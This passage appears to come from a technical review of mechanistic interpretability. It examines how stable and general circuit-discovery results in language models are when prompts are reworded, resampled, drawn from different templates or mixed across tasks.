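G is the log probability of the first sentence's verb minus that of the partner's verb. G_b is its average on the first sentences, G_s its average on the partners, and G_swap its average on the first sentences after the swap. On the original template these were 3.48, −3.48 and −2.29, so sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that swapping 18 neurons and one head had the same effect as changing the noun. The rest of the model keeps running during the swap, so the score measures how far the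 circuit controls whether the verb is singular or plural, not whether the circuit could produce a verb alone. Faithfulness is closer to a measure of the latter.

| Test | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
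| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 78% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the other noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Longer phrase in between | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Opening word | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
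| 13 new subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verbs | "runs" or "run" in place of "is" or "are" | 85% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The stones of the dolmen | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

Most scores stay within a few points of the original 83 per cent when grammar, vocabulary or position changes. This range of tests is much wider than any that researchers have run on the IOI circuit. The Wikipedia result is all the more impressive because nobody wrote those sentences for the experiment.

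The Wikipedia test is still selective. Its 80 items, half with singular and half with plural subjects, come from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every item opens with "The" and a noun, usually followed by "of", as in "The tone of these chapters". These are natural sentences, but they have nearly the same structure as the original template. The researchers also wrote each partner sentence by hand, changed past-tense verbs to the present, and required subjects and verbs to be single tokens. The test has no questions, pronoun subjects, or sentences preceded by a paragraph of text. It shows that the circuit works on real vocabulary and real phrases of varying length, but gives less evidence about how the circuit handles the variety of sentence forms in ordinary text.

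The circuit clearly failed on the prompt with an adverb, "The guard near the doctors often". The swap moved the model's preference less than half of the way, and on average the model still favoured the original verb. The researchers suggest that the eight neurons near the verb may be specific to predictions that follow a noun phrase. The last word needn't be a noun, since the circuit reached 80 per cent on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. But that whole prompt is a noun phrase, and so are the other successful examples apart from their openings. Only the failed prompt has a word between the complete subject and its verb.

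A different weakness appeared when the researchers took the swapped activations from another template. Activations from longer sentences worked well in the simple sentences, with a sufficiency of 85 to 93 per cent, but activations from "The guard" reached only 53 to 59 per cent in the longer ones. A circuit can therefore pass on two templates separately without its activations being interchangeable between them. The researchers don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the head's activation in "The guard" is a weaker version of the signal that longer sentences depend on, because the subject is also the last word before the verb and the model doesn't have to carry the number from one word to another.

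### Why circuits pass and why they fail

A circuit can pass on new prompts because it contains a large part of the model. Any circuit needs some general components, such as those that process word identity, and a circuit with enough of them may do well on many kinds of prompt without explaining much of the behaviour under study. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found signs of this across five models and six tasks, including IOI and addition. They ablated each task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks. With circuits from EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of the other tasks. The circuits of different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, largely because they shared MLP blocks.

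A fair test therefore needs a comparison, such as another task's circuit or a random subgraph of the same size, run on the same new prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, includes the random comparison. All twelve circuits in one of its experiments beat their random counterparts, though one did so by a factor of only 1.2. Whether a circuit passes can also depend on the test method, even when the prompts stay the same. The twelve circuits all scored at least 0.91 under patching, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

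The agreement circuit is less open to this objection than most. It contains about one in 6,000 of the MLP neurons in the layers and positions that the researchers considered, and the paired sentences differ only in grammatical number, so swapping activations does not change what the sentences have in common. Being small does not protect a circuit from S2 hacking, however. In that case, the circuit did well because the ablation had removed too much, including the part of the model that made the task hard. Only a comparison with the full model's score on the same prompts revealed the problem.

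A circuit's failure on new prompts can also be misleading, because the full model's behaviour may have changed. On TripleIO prompts, GPT-2 small's preference for the right name is about a third of its usual strength. A circuit whose preference fell by the same proportion would perform worse but still explain the model correctly. If the model stops doing the task, a low circuit score is not evidence about how general the circuit is. Researchers therefore have to first check how well the full model does the task on the new prompts.

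The prompts with the adverb pass that check. Pythia-1b's average preference for the right verb was 3.70 with the adverb and 3.48 without it, so the behaviour was intact and the circuit was missing something. With the adverb, the model may use the same subject neurons and the same head but different neurons to turn number into a verb, or it may send the information by another route. The researchers propose keeping the earlier part of the circuit fixed and searching for new neurons after the adverb, which means running discovery again on the prompts where the old circuit failed.

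## Repeating circuit discovery with reworded prompts

Researchers can run discovery again on reworded prompts and compare the new circuit with the first. Differences between the two may not come from the rewording, because circuits usually differ even when the wording stays the same. A new sample of prompts gives slightly different average scores, so some connections enter or leave the circuit.

The overlap between circuits found on original and reworded prompts means little unless it is compared with the overlap between circuits found on two samples of the original prompts. Suppose the circuit found on reworded prompts has a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 with the original. If the two original samples give circuits that overlap by 0.9, the rewording has changed the circuit a good deal. If they also overlap by only 0.6, sampling alone could explain the result, and there is no evidence that the wording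 mattered.

Méloux and colleagues measure the structural stability of a set of circuits C₁ to C_N as the average overlap over all pairs:

stability = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ J(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), summed over i < j, where J is the Jaccard overlap.

The effect of rewording is then the overlap between circuits from different samples with the same wording, minus the overlap between circuits from different wordings. In the example above, the effect is 0.3 in the first case and zero in the second.

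### Three ways to change the data

Méloux and colleagues reran circuit discovery with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, changing the data in three ways. They paraphrased the prompts, generated new datasets for the same task, and made 100 bootstrap resamples of the original dataset. For each resample, they drew prompts with replacement until they had as many as in the original, so some prompts appear several times and about a third don't appear at all.

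The researchers also report circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Averaged over all models and tasks, overlap was 0.56 and circuit error 0.44 for bootstrap resampling, 0.79 and 0.30 for new datasets, and 0.80 and 0.15 for paraphrasing. But these averages cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. A fairer comparison uses only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests share.

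| Source of change | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits no more than drawing new prompts did. Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. Of the three conditions in their published figures, paraphrasing gives the highest overlap between circuits, although *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* cites a 2025 version of the study as evidence that paraphrased prompts can produce very different circuits.

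The low overlap under bootstrap resampling is puzzling, because a new dataset should change the circuit at least as much. A new dataset has about the same sampling error as a bootstrap resample of the same size, and it also contains prompts that the original lacked. The circuit errors suggest that the runs differed in some other way. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for the circuits from new datasets.

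Circuit size may be the reason. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings of the method for the instruction-tuned model on IOI, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, with errors between 0.69 and 0.82. The bootstrap error for that model and task was also 0.69, so those circuits were probably just as small. At that size, small differences change the overlap score a lot. Two circuits of six connections score 0.71 if they differ in one connection and 0.50 if they differ in two. Comparing new datasets with paraphrases is therefore safer than comparing either with the bootstrap.

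Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap over at least 100 bootstrap resamples is above 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only the agreement task in GPT-2 small passes, with every resample producing the same circuit. The next best combination scored 0.69.

### Why small changes in score become large changes in circuits

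A connection's score differs a lot between prompts. Using exact patching on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.6 per cent of the mean.

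Even small errors in the scores can change the circuit, because the selection step either keeps a connection or drops it. Suppose a circuit has 100 places and 80 connections are always chosen. If the last 20 places are filled from 60 others with almost equal scores, two samples will agree on only about seven of those places by chance. Even with the same 80 strongest connections, the two circuits then share 87 connections out of 113 and score 0.77.

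Real circuits show a similar pattern. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, varying both the data and the settings. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits. The most frequent connection, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5 per cent. If circuits share a stable core of connections and differ in the rest, that would explain why their overlap can be low even when the main components stay the same. Jaccard overlap alone can't show whether circuits share such a core.

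Some of the instability comes from the approximation that produces the scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a replacement for EAP-IG called conductance-based EAP (CEAP). Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps. If a_k is the activation after k steps and g_k the slope of the metric at that point, the scores are

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σ g_k

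CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k).

EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation, while CEAP multiplies each step's slope by the change in that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in a step where the slope is 0 and by 0.1 in a step where the slope is 2. It contributes 0.2 to the output, which is what CEAP gives, but EAP-IG gives 1.0.

The researchers tested CEAP and EAP-IG on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they were not consistently more faithful. A resampling baseline is therefore specific to the method as well as the model and task, and an effect of rewording is harder to detect with a noisy method.

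### Rewording an instruction and renaming its labels

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* provides the clearest comparison between rewording and resampling. It looks for circuits in models that rate text from 1 to 5. To get a baseline, the researchers split each task's prompt pairs into two random halves, found a circuit on each half, and measured the overlap. They repeated this ten times. They then found new circuits on two versions of the prompts. One had a reworded instruction, and the other also had a rephrased question and new labels before each piece of text.

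They did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the overlap when each circuit has 100 connections.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
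| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The researchers conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. In their example, Qwen2.5-7B on the inference task with 200 connections, the reworded circuit overlapped the original by 74.9 per cent, while circuits from two halves of the data overlapped by 65 to 70 per cent. The averages in the table support this conclusion, but rewording gave a lower overlap than the split halves in four of the six cases, by 8 to 18 percentage points, and a higher one in the other two.

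The baseline is also too low to serve as a ceiling, although the researchers call it one. Each half had fewer than 100 prompt pairs and used different sentences from the other half, whereas the original and reworded prompts use the same sentences. The overlap between the original and reworded prompts' circuits can therefore exceed the baseline, as it did for Gemma-3-12B on grammar, and the comparison could miss a modest effect of rewording. The researchers put the split-half overlap for these cases at 65 to 80 per cent, which doesn't fit their figure of 35 per cent for Gemma-3-12B on grammar. A fairer test would trace every circuit on the same number of prompts and compare new sentences in the old wording with new sentences in the new wording.

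Renaming the labels had a larger effect, which these problems can't account for. The average overlap fell to 0.42, and in five of the six cases it was within the range of 0.24 to 0.49 that the researchers give for circuits from different rating tasks. By this measure, a change such as "Sentence:" to "Input:" could alter a circuit about as much as changing the task would. The researchers suggest that some of the circuit depends on the labels themselves. Because they rephrased the question at the same time, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

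The components changed less than the connections between them. Even with the labels renamed, the circuits shared 51 to 66 per cent of their attention heads and MLP blocks. Changing the method had a similar effect on the connections. When the researchers used the same prompts but calculated the gradients by different rules, the two sets of 200-connection circuits overlapped by 42 per cent on average.

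No single baseline suits every study, because the overlap varies with the model and the number of prompt pairs. With halves of the same size for both models, circuits for rating Yelp reviews overlapped by 78 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B but only 22 per cent in Gemma-3-12B. Against these baselines, a 40 per cent overlap between two wordings would be a large drop in Qwen2.5-14B and no drop in Gemma-3-12B. Using all 500 available pairs instead of 145 raised Gemma-3-12B's baseline to 47 per cent.

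### Templates that activate different circuits

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a much stronger effect of templates. For each task, the researchers took 1,000 prompts written in several templates, used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between the groups.

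The overlap within each group serves as a baseline. If single-prompt circuits were just noisy, they would differ as much within a template as between templates. The researchers also ranked all the connections by score for each prompt, without choosing a circuit, and the same two groups appeared, so the result doesn't depend on where they set the cutoff.

The researchers report that templates also produced different circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. The IOI evidence for GPT-2 small is weaker. The researchers wanted circuits that scored within 0.2 of perfect faithfulness on average, but did not reach this target even with 6,000 connections, nearly a fifth of the model's total. Two random circuits of that size would already overlap by about 0.10.

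The agreement templates differ from one another far more than the wordings of an instruction do. The 15 pairs include "The senators like to watch television shows and" as well as "The teachers the parent", which has the grammar of "The teachers the parent likes". In some templates, the noun that changes between the clean and corrupted prompts is the last word. In others it comes several words earlier, so the model has to carry the noun's number forward to the verb's position. This could account for much of the division, although the researchers don't test it.

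The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b gives this explanation some support, since activations from "The guard", where the subject is the last word, transferred poorly to longer sentences. The same circuit worked on many constructions, but the researchers who found it fixed its components in advance and didn't rerun discovery on each template. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other.

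### Whether a circuit for a whole task is attainable

Since people can express a task in endless templates, the researchers argue that "identifying a comprehensive circuit for a particular task may be an unattainable goal". If each template can activate a different circuit, no set of prompts, however large, can guarantee that a new template won't activate another circuit. The researchers also conclude that someone who changes a model's behaviour by adjusting a task circuit can't be sure how the model will behave on templates that weren't used to find that circuit.

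The first step of this argument is sound, but it doesn't follow that the number of circuits is also endless. In their own agreement data, 30 templates produced two main groups. A model might have a few circuits for a task, with some feature of the sentence determining which one it uses. A complete account would then describe each circuit and that feature. To estimate the number of circuits, researchers could keep adding templates and record how often a new one falls outside the existing groups. They could do this, for example, by grouping the circuits of single prompts.

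The researchers propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would give circuit discovery a clear target, but every task would then have one circuit by definition, so discovery would no longer test whether the model handles all cases of subject–verb agreement the same way.

To show the danger for steering, they give a case of a circuit from one prompt failing on another. They found a circuit of 712 connections for the sentence about senators and one of 754 for the sentence about teachers and a parent. The circuits' overlap was 0.13, around ten times the level expected by chance. They then ran each sentence with the other's circuit and measured the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones.

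| | Senators sentence | Teachers sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Its own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other sentence's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

On the teachers sentence, the senators circuit left the model favouring verbs of the wrong number. The researchers conclude that the circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. A simpler possibility is that the circuit had no effect. In their method, everything outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt, so a circuit with no effect would leave the model with its answer to that prompt, which is normally the wrong verb form. To show a reversal, the score would have to be lower than the full model's score on the corrupted prompt, which they don't report for this case.

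The failure matters either way, because the senators circuit would not have produced the intended verb for the teachers sentence. The circuit from the teachers sentence, however, kept most of the effect on the senators sentence. Because this is a single pair of sentences, it shows that a circuit can fail badly on another template but not how often this happens.

### A test on weight-sparse models

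The researchers regard separate circuits for separate templates as a flaw in the model, since a person could handle all the sentences with one rule. They therefore asked whether a different kind of training would make a model use one circuit for the whole task. Weight-sparse models are a natural candidate because their training forces most of the weights to be zero, which is known to make task circuits smaller. With so few connections available, a model might have to reuse the same ones for every template.

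They tested published models trained on code, using two Python tasks. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it has to predict what follows "else" or "elif", which need different continuations. Each circuit contained about 5 per cent of the model's connections, so two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of roughly 0.03.

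| Model | Overlap between templates, quotation marks | Overlap between templates, "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Dense, comparable to the 3.7 million model | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates. But overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose, about as much as overlap between quotation-mark templates did. A smaller model may have to use the same components for many unrelated purposes, which would raise the overlap between any two circuits. The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, because they predict text about equally well. In that comparison, sparsity didn't increase overlap.

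The researchers conclude that sparsity doesn't solve the problem, and their figures support this for the models they tested. But different templates don't always produce nearly separate circuits. The overlap between templates was far above zero in every model, dense or sparse, unlike the overlap between the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Studies that compare wordings often report faithfulness as well as overlap, but faithfulness can be misleading on individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures unfaithfulness as how far the faithfulness score is from 1, so 0 is perfect. On one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27. Adding connections should have lowered that number, but it rose to about 80. The researchers had found the circuit on that prompt alone,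 so averaging over different prompts can't have caused the problem.

They first point out that the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is close to zero when the full model's preference barely changes between the corrupted and clean prompts. Suppose the full model's preference for the right verb changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. Unfaithfulness is then 20, although the circuit and the model differ by only 0.2. In their data, the prompts with the worst unfaithfulness tended to have small denominators, and the gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on those prompts.

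A second effect makes these prompts look even worse. The researchers compared a prompt where the model responds strongly with one where it responds weakly. On the weak prompt, the most important connections contributed much less, while the contributions of minor connections changed little. They call this selective contribution scaling. It spreads the total effect over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

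The unfaithfulness score therefore depends on how researchers combine results across prompts. Suppose we combine the prompt above with one where the model's preference changes by 1.0 and the circuit's by 0.9. The average of the two unfaithfulness scores is about 10. If we instead add up the changes before computing the score, the total is 1.11 for the circuit and 1.01 for the model, and the unfaithfulness is only 0.1. The researchers recommend the second method, which the usual formula also uses when it takes the average logit difference over a dataset.

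Rewording a prompt can weaken a model's response without changing the components it uses. If researchers score each prompt separately, dividing the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses by the full model's response, a few prompts with weak responses can make a circuit appear to fail on the new wording. Researchers could check for this by also reporting the gap before division and the size of the full model's response.

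### Using paraphrases to find the circuit

Zhang and colleagues average out variation in wording. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks components without corrupted prompts. It takes several paraphrases of each prompt, calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase, and averages these gradients. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the loss. The method then looks for directions that many prompts share within each layer and ranks attention heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions.

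They tested it on 12 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and five paraphrases of each prompt. Before ranking any components, they compared how much the gradients differed between paraphrases of the same prompt with how much the averaged gradients differed between prompts. This is another way to compare the effects of rewording and resampling, using gradients instead of finished circuits.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Difference between paraphrases, divided by difference between prompts |
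|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, binary version | 0.13 |
| Naming a country's capital | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than with years | 0.34 |
| Greater-Than with prices | 0.53 |
| IOI | 0.57 |
| Identifying the colour of an object | 0.81 |

The ratio was below 1 on all 12 tasks, so changing the wording changed the gradient less than changing the prompt did. The comparison is conservative, because averaging over paraphrases brings the gradients of different prompts closer together. The result fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing changed circuits no more than new datasets did. But the ratio depends heavily on the task, and for object colours the wording mattered almost as much as the prompt.

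On IOI, the ten attention heads that the method ranked highest in GPT-2 small all belong to the circuit from 2022. EAP-IG did equally well with corrupted prompts. The method can therefore recover the most important heads from paraphrases, without a carefully matched pair of sentences. Agreement on these ten heads is weaker evidence about the circuit's other 16 heads, or about the connections between heads.

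Zhang and colleagues expect the noise from individual wordings to shrink with the square root of the number of paraphrases, so going from five to twenty would halve it. This scaling holds only for effects that vary independently between paraphrases. If every paraphrase of an IOI prompt still joined the two names with "and", adding paraphrases would make the estimate of the circuit more precise, but the circuit might still depend on that word.

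## Mixed datasets, single-prompt circuits and grouping

Datasets for circuit discovery often contain several templates, and the usual procedure averages each connection's score over all the prompts before selecting a circuit. Averaging removes noise if the model handles every template the same way. Otherwise, it mixes scores from different mechanisms, and the circuit may not match what the model does on any one prompt.

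### What averaging does to two templates

Suppose a dataset contains templates A and B, and a researcher can keep only two of three connections. Connection a matters only for template A, b matters only for template B, and c matters a little for both.

| Connection | Score on template A | Score on template B | Mean, 50/50 mix | Mean, 90/10 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
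| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The researcher would keep connections a and c on template A alone, and b and c on template B alone. In an even mix, a and b have the highest means, so the result combines the main parts of two circuits. It includes a and b, which the model never uses together, and omits c, the one connection the model uses on every prompt.

If template A supplies 90 per cent of the prompts, the researcher keeps a and c and loses b. In this example, the researcher keeps b only if template B supplies more than a fifth of the prompts. That share may depend only on how many sentences a program generated from each template.

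Measuring faithfulness over the whole dataset wouldn't reveal the loss. If the effects add up, the full model's effect is 1.2 on either template. The circuit of a and b recovers 1.0 on each template, or 83 per cent. The circuit of a and c recovers the full 1.2 on template A but only 0.2 on template B, which averages to 92 per cent over the 90/10 dataset. The second circuit scores higher even though it misses most of the effect on template B, and a researcher would have to score the templates separately to notice.

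Averaging can also hide a connection that matters on every prompt. If a connection scores 1 on template A and −1 on template B, its mean score over an even mix of the two is zero.

### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by mixing clearly different tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity binding prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks about one box. For example, it might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". Each discovery set had 600 prompts, and each circuit consisted of the top 5 per cent of the model's connections. They scored every circuit on 200 new prompts from each task.

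The table gives the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using EAP-IG.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. The contrast is even sharper in GPT-2 small, where the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on IOI, while the circuit from an even mix of the two tasks scored 0.63 on each. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it covers two unrelated computations.

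Across all the models, methods and proportions Rai and colleagues tried, 88 to 99 per cent of a mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two tasks' own circuits. For addition and entity binding, 28 per cent appeared in both circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. The researchers take this as evidence that the mixed circuit combines parts of two mechanisms rather than being a new one that both tasks share. Their interpretation is reasonable, but averaging nearly guarantees such a high overlap. The mean of two scores can't exceed the larger one, so a connection that ranks high in the mixture will usually rank high for at least one task.

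The same figures show that these circuits have spare capacity. All three are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43 per cent of the addition circuit's connections, yet it is just as faithful on addition. The model evidently didn't need the rest or could replace them with others. In a model with about a million connections, a circuit with 5 per cent of them has tens of thousands, enough for both tasks. That may be why the minority task survived better than b did in the example above. When the researchers varied the mixture in steps of 10 per cent, both tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored nearly as well as with their own circuits through most of the range. In GPT-2 small, IOI reached 88 per cent of its own circuit's score when it made up 30 per cent of the prompts, and equalled its own circuit's score at 40 per cent.

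The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and in the one that the researchers tested with exact patching. With plain EAP it appeared in seven of nine. In one of the exceptions, the circuit from the addition and entity binding mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only one task. It still contained 73 per cent of the connections in the entity binding circuit, so a circuit can contain most of another circuit's parts without being able to perform its task. Rai and colleagues conclude only that discovery can merge mechanisms without the faithfulness score revealing it.

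### Variants of the same task

No one would mix addition and entity binding prompts by accident, so the more practical question is whether prompts for one task can also require different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some IOI variants have three people or an extra sentence, and others replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The entity binding variants change the number of boxes, the position of the box in question or the punctuation. The researchers compared only variants meant to differ in one respect.

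For each pair they found a circuit C on each variant and measured how much worse the circuit from variant i does on variant j's prompts than variant j's own circuit:

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j),

where f is faithfulness and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j. Some shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts. To estimate this, they resampled a variant's test set twice, took the difference between its own circuit's two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The value that 95 per cent of these differences fell below is the variant's noise floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall is above both variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056.

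| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The total mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies three quarters of the pairs. Every sequence completion pair transferred both ways, but only one in seven IOI pairs did.

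The 86 one-way cases are hard to interpret. On prompts about the last of eight boxes, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's circuit for the first box scored 0.27, while its circuit for the last box scored 0.93. The circuit for the last box also passed on prompts about the first box. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Another possible explanation is that some circuits are better than others. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.85 on a pool of ABBA and BABA prompts, while the circuit found on that pool scored 0.73. The noise floor accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the circuits, which would also change with new discovery prompts.

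A circuit also passes the transfer test if it scores above 1, as the circuit for the last box did on prompts about the first box (1.22). Such a score can be a sign that the circuit is an inaccurate description of the model, as with the original IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names.

When two circuits each fail on the other's prompts, that is better evidence of different mechanisms than failure in one direction, because neither circuit can simply be the better one. This happened in seven pairs. In all three models, the IOI circuits for names and for "Person X" failed on each other's prompts, with shortfalls of 0.27 and 0.13 in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so did the circuits for IOI prompts with three people and for prompts with an extra sentence. The other three pairs compare the last box with an earlier one. Some of the failures are narrow, including one with a shortfall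 of 0.059 against a floor of 0.053. Changing names to letters also alters more than the vocabulary, since those prompts end in "gave a drink to Person" and the model has to continue from "Person" instead of "to".

The two circuits in each of these seven failed pairs had a Jaccard overlap of 0.30 to 0.48, far above chance but below the 0.58 for circuits from two halves of a single variant. The failed pairs therefore still shared many connections, unlike the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small, whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55).

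### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

If prompts for one task can call for different circuits, researchers could sort the prompts into groups first and look for a circuit in each. Rai and colleagues propose this under the name data-driven circuit discovery. The sorting can use any method, and theirs works on the scores of single prompts:

1. Score every connection for each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
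2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that together hold 99 per cent of the total absolute score. Each prompt is now a long list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, which places each prompt in the group whose centre is nearest.
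5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

The algorithm groups the prompts without task or template labels. To choose K, the number of groups, the researchers use the gap statistic, which compares how tight the groups are with how tight they would be in data without structure. As a control, they split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes.

The method worked well on mixtures of different tasks: in all three models, every group contained prompts from a single task. GPT-2 small's prompts formed three groups for sequence completion and four for IOI. Circuits from one task's groups scored near zero on almost all of the other task's prompts. Random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits were faithful to both. The separation by task is a useful check of the method, though a researcher could have separated the same prompts by reading them.

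Variants of one task were harder. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the algorithm separated the variants. All the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity binding prompts were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent under random assignment. But the groups' circuits didn't always divide by variant. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups produced a boundary between variants in two of the seven.

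For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Where circuits transfer in both directions, there may be no division to find, so this result doesn't count against the method. For the 86 pairs where circuits transfer in only one direction, either the method misses real differences or many of the pairs don't have any.

The researchers also had to set the number of groups, K, themselves. On mixtures of two or three variants, the gap statistic chose a median of ten groups, so they set K to the true number of variants. They used the same K for the random groups, which makes the comparison fair, but nobody would know the true number for a collection of unlabelled text.

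Some of the groups are still informative. In both larger models, the method isolated prompts about the first and last of the eight boxes but mixed together most of the prompts about the boxes in between. On IOI, it separated most ABBA prompts from most BABA prompts in GPT-2 small but grouped the two orders together in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by running each circuit on the other groups' prompts.

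### Tracing one prompt in a single pass

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also sort IOI prompts by their circuits, but they trace the circuits with a different method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication). It runs the model once on one prompt and needs no corrupted prompt. They use it to find out why each important attention head attended where it did.

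A head decides how much to attend from one word, the destination, to another, the source, by computing a score for the pair. Leaving out some details, the score is

score(d, s) = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(x_s · v_k), summed over k.

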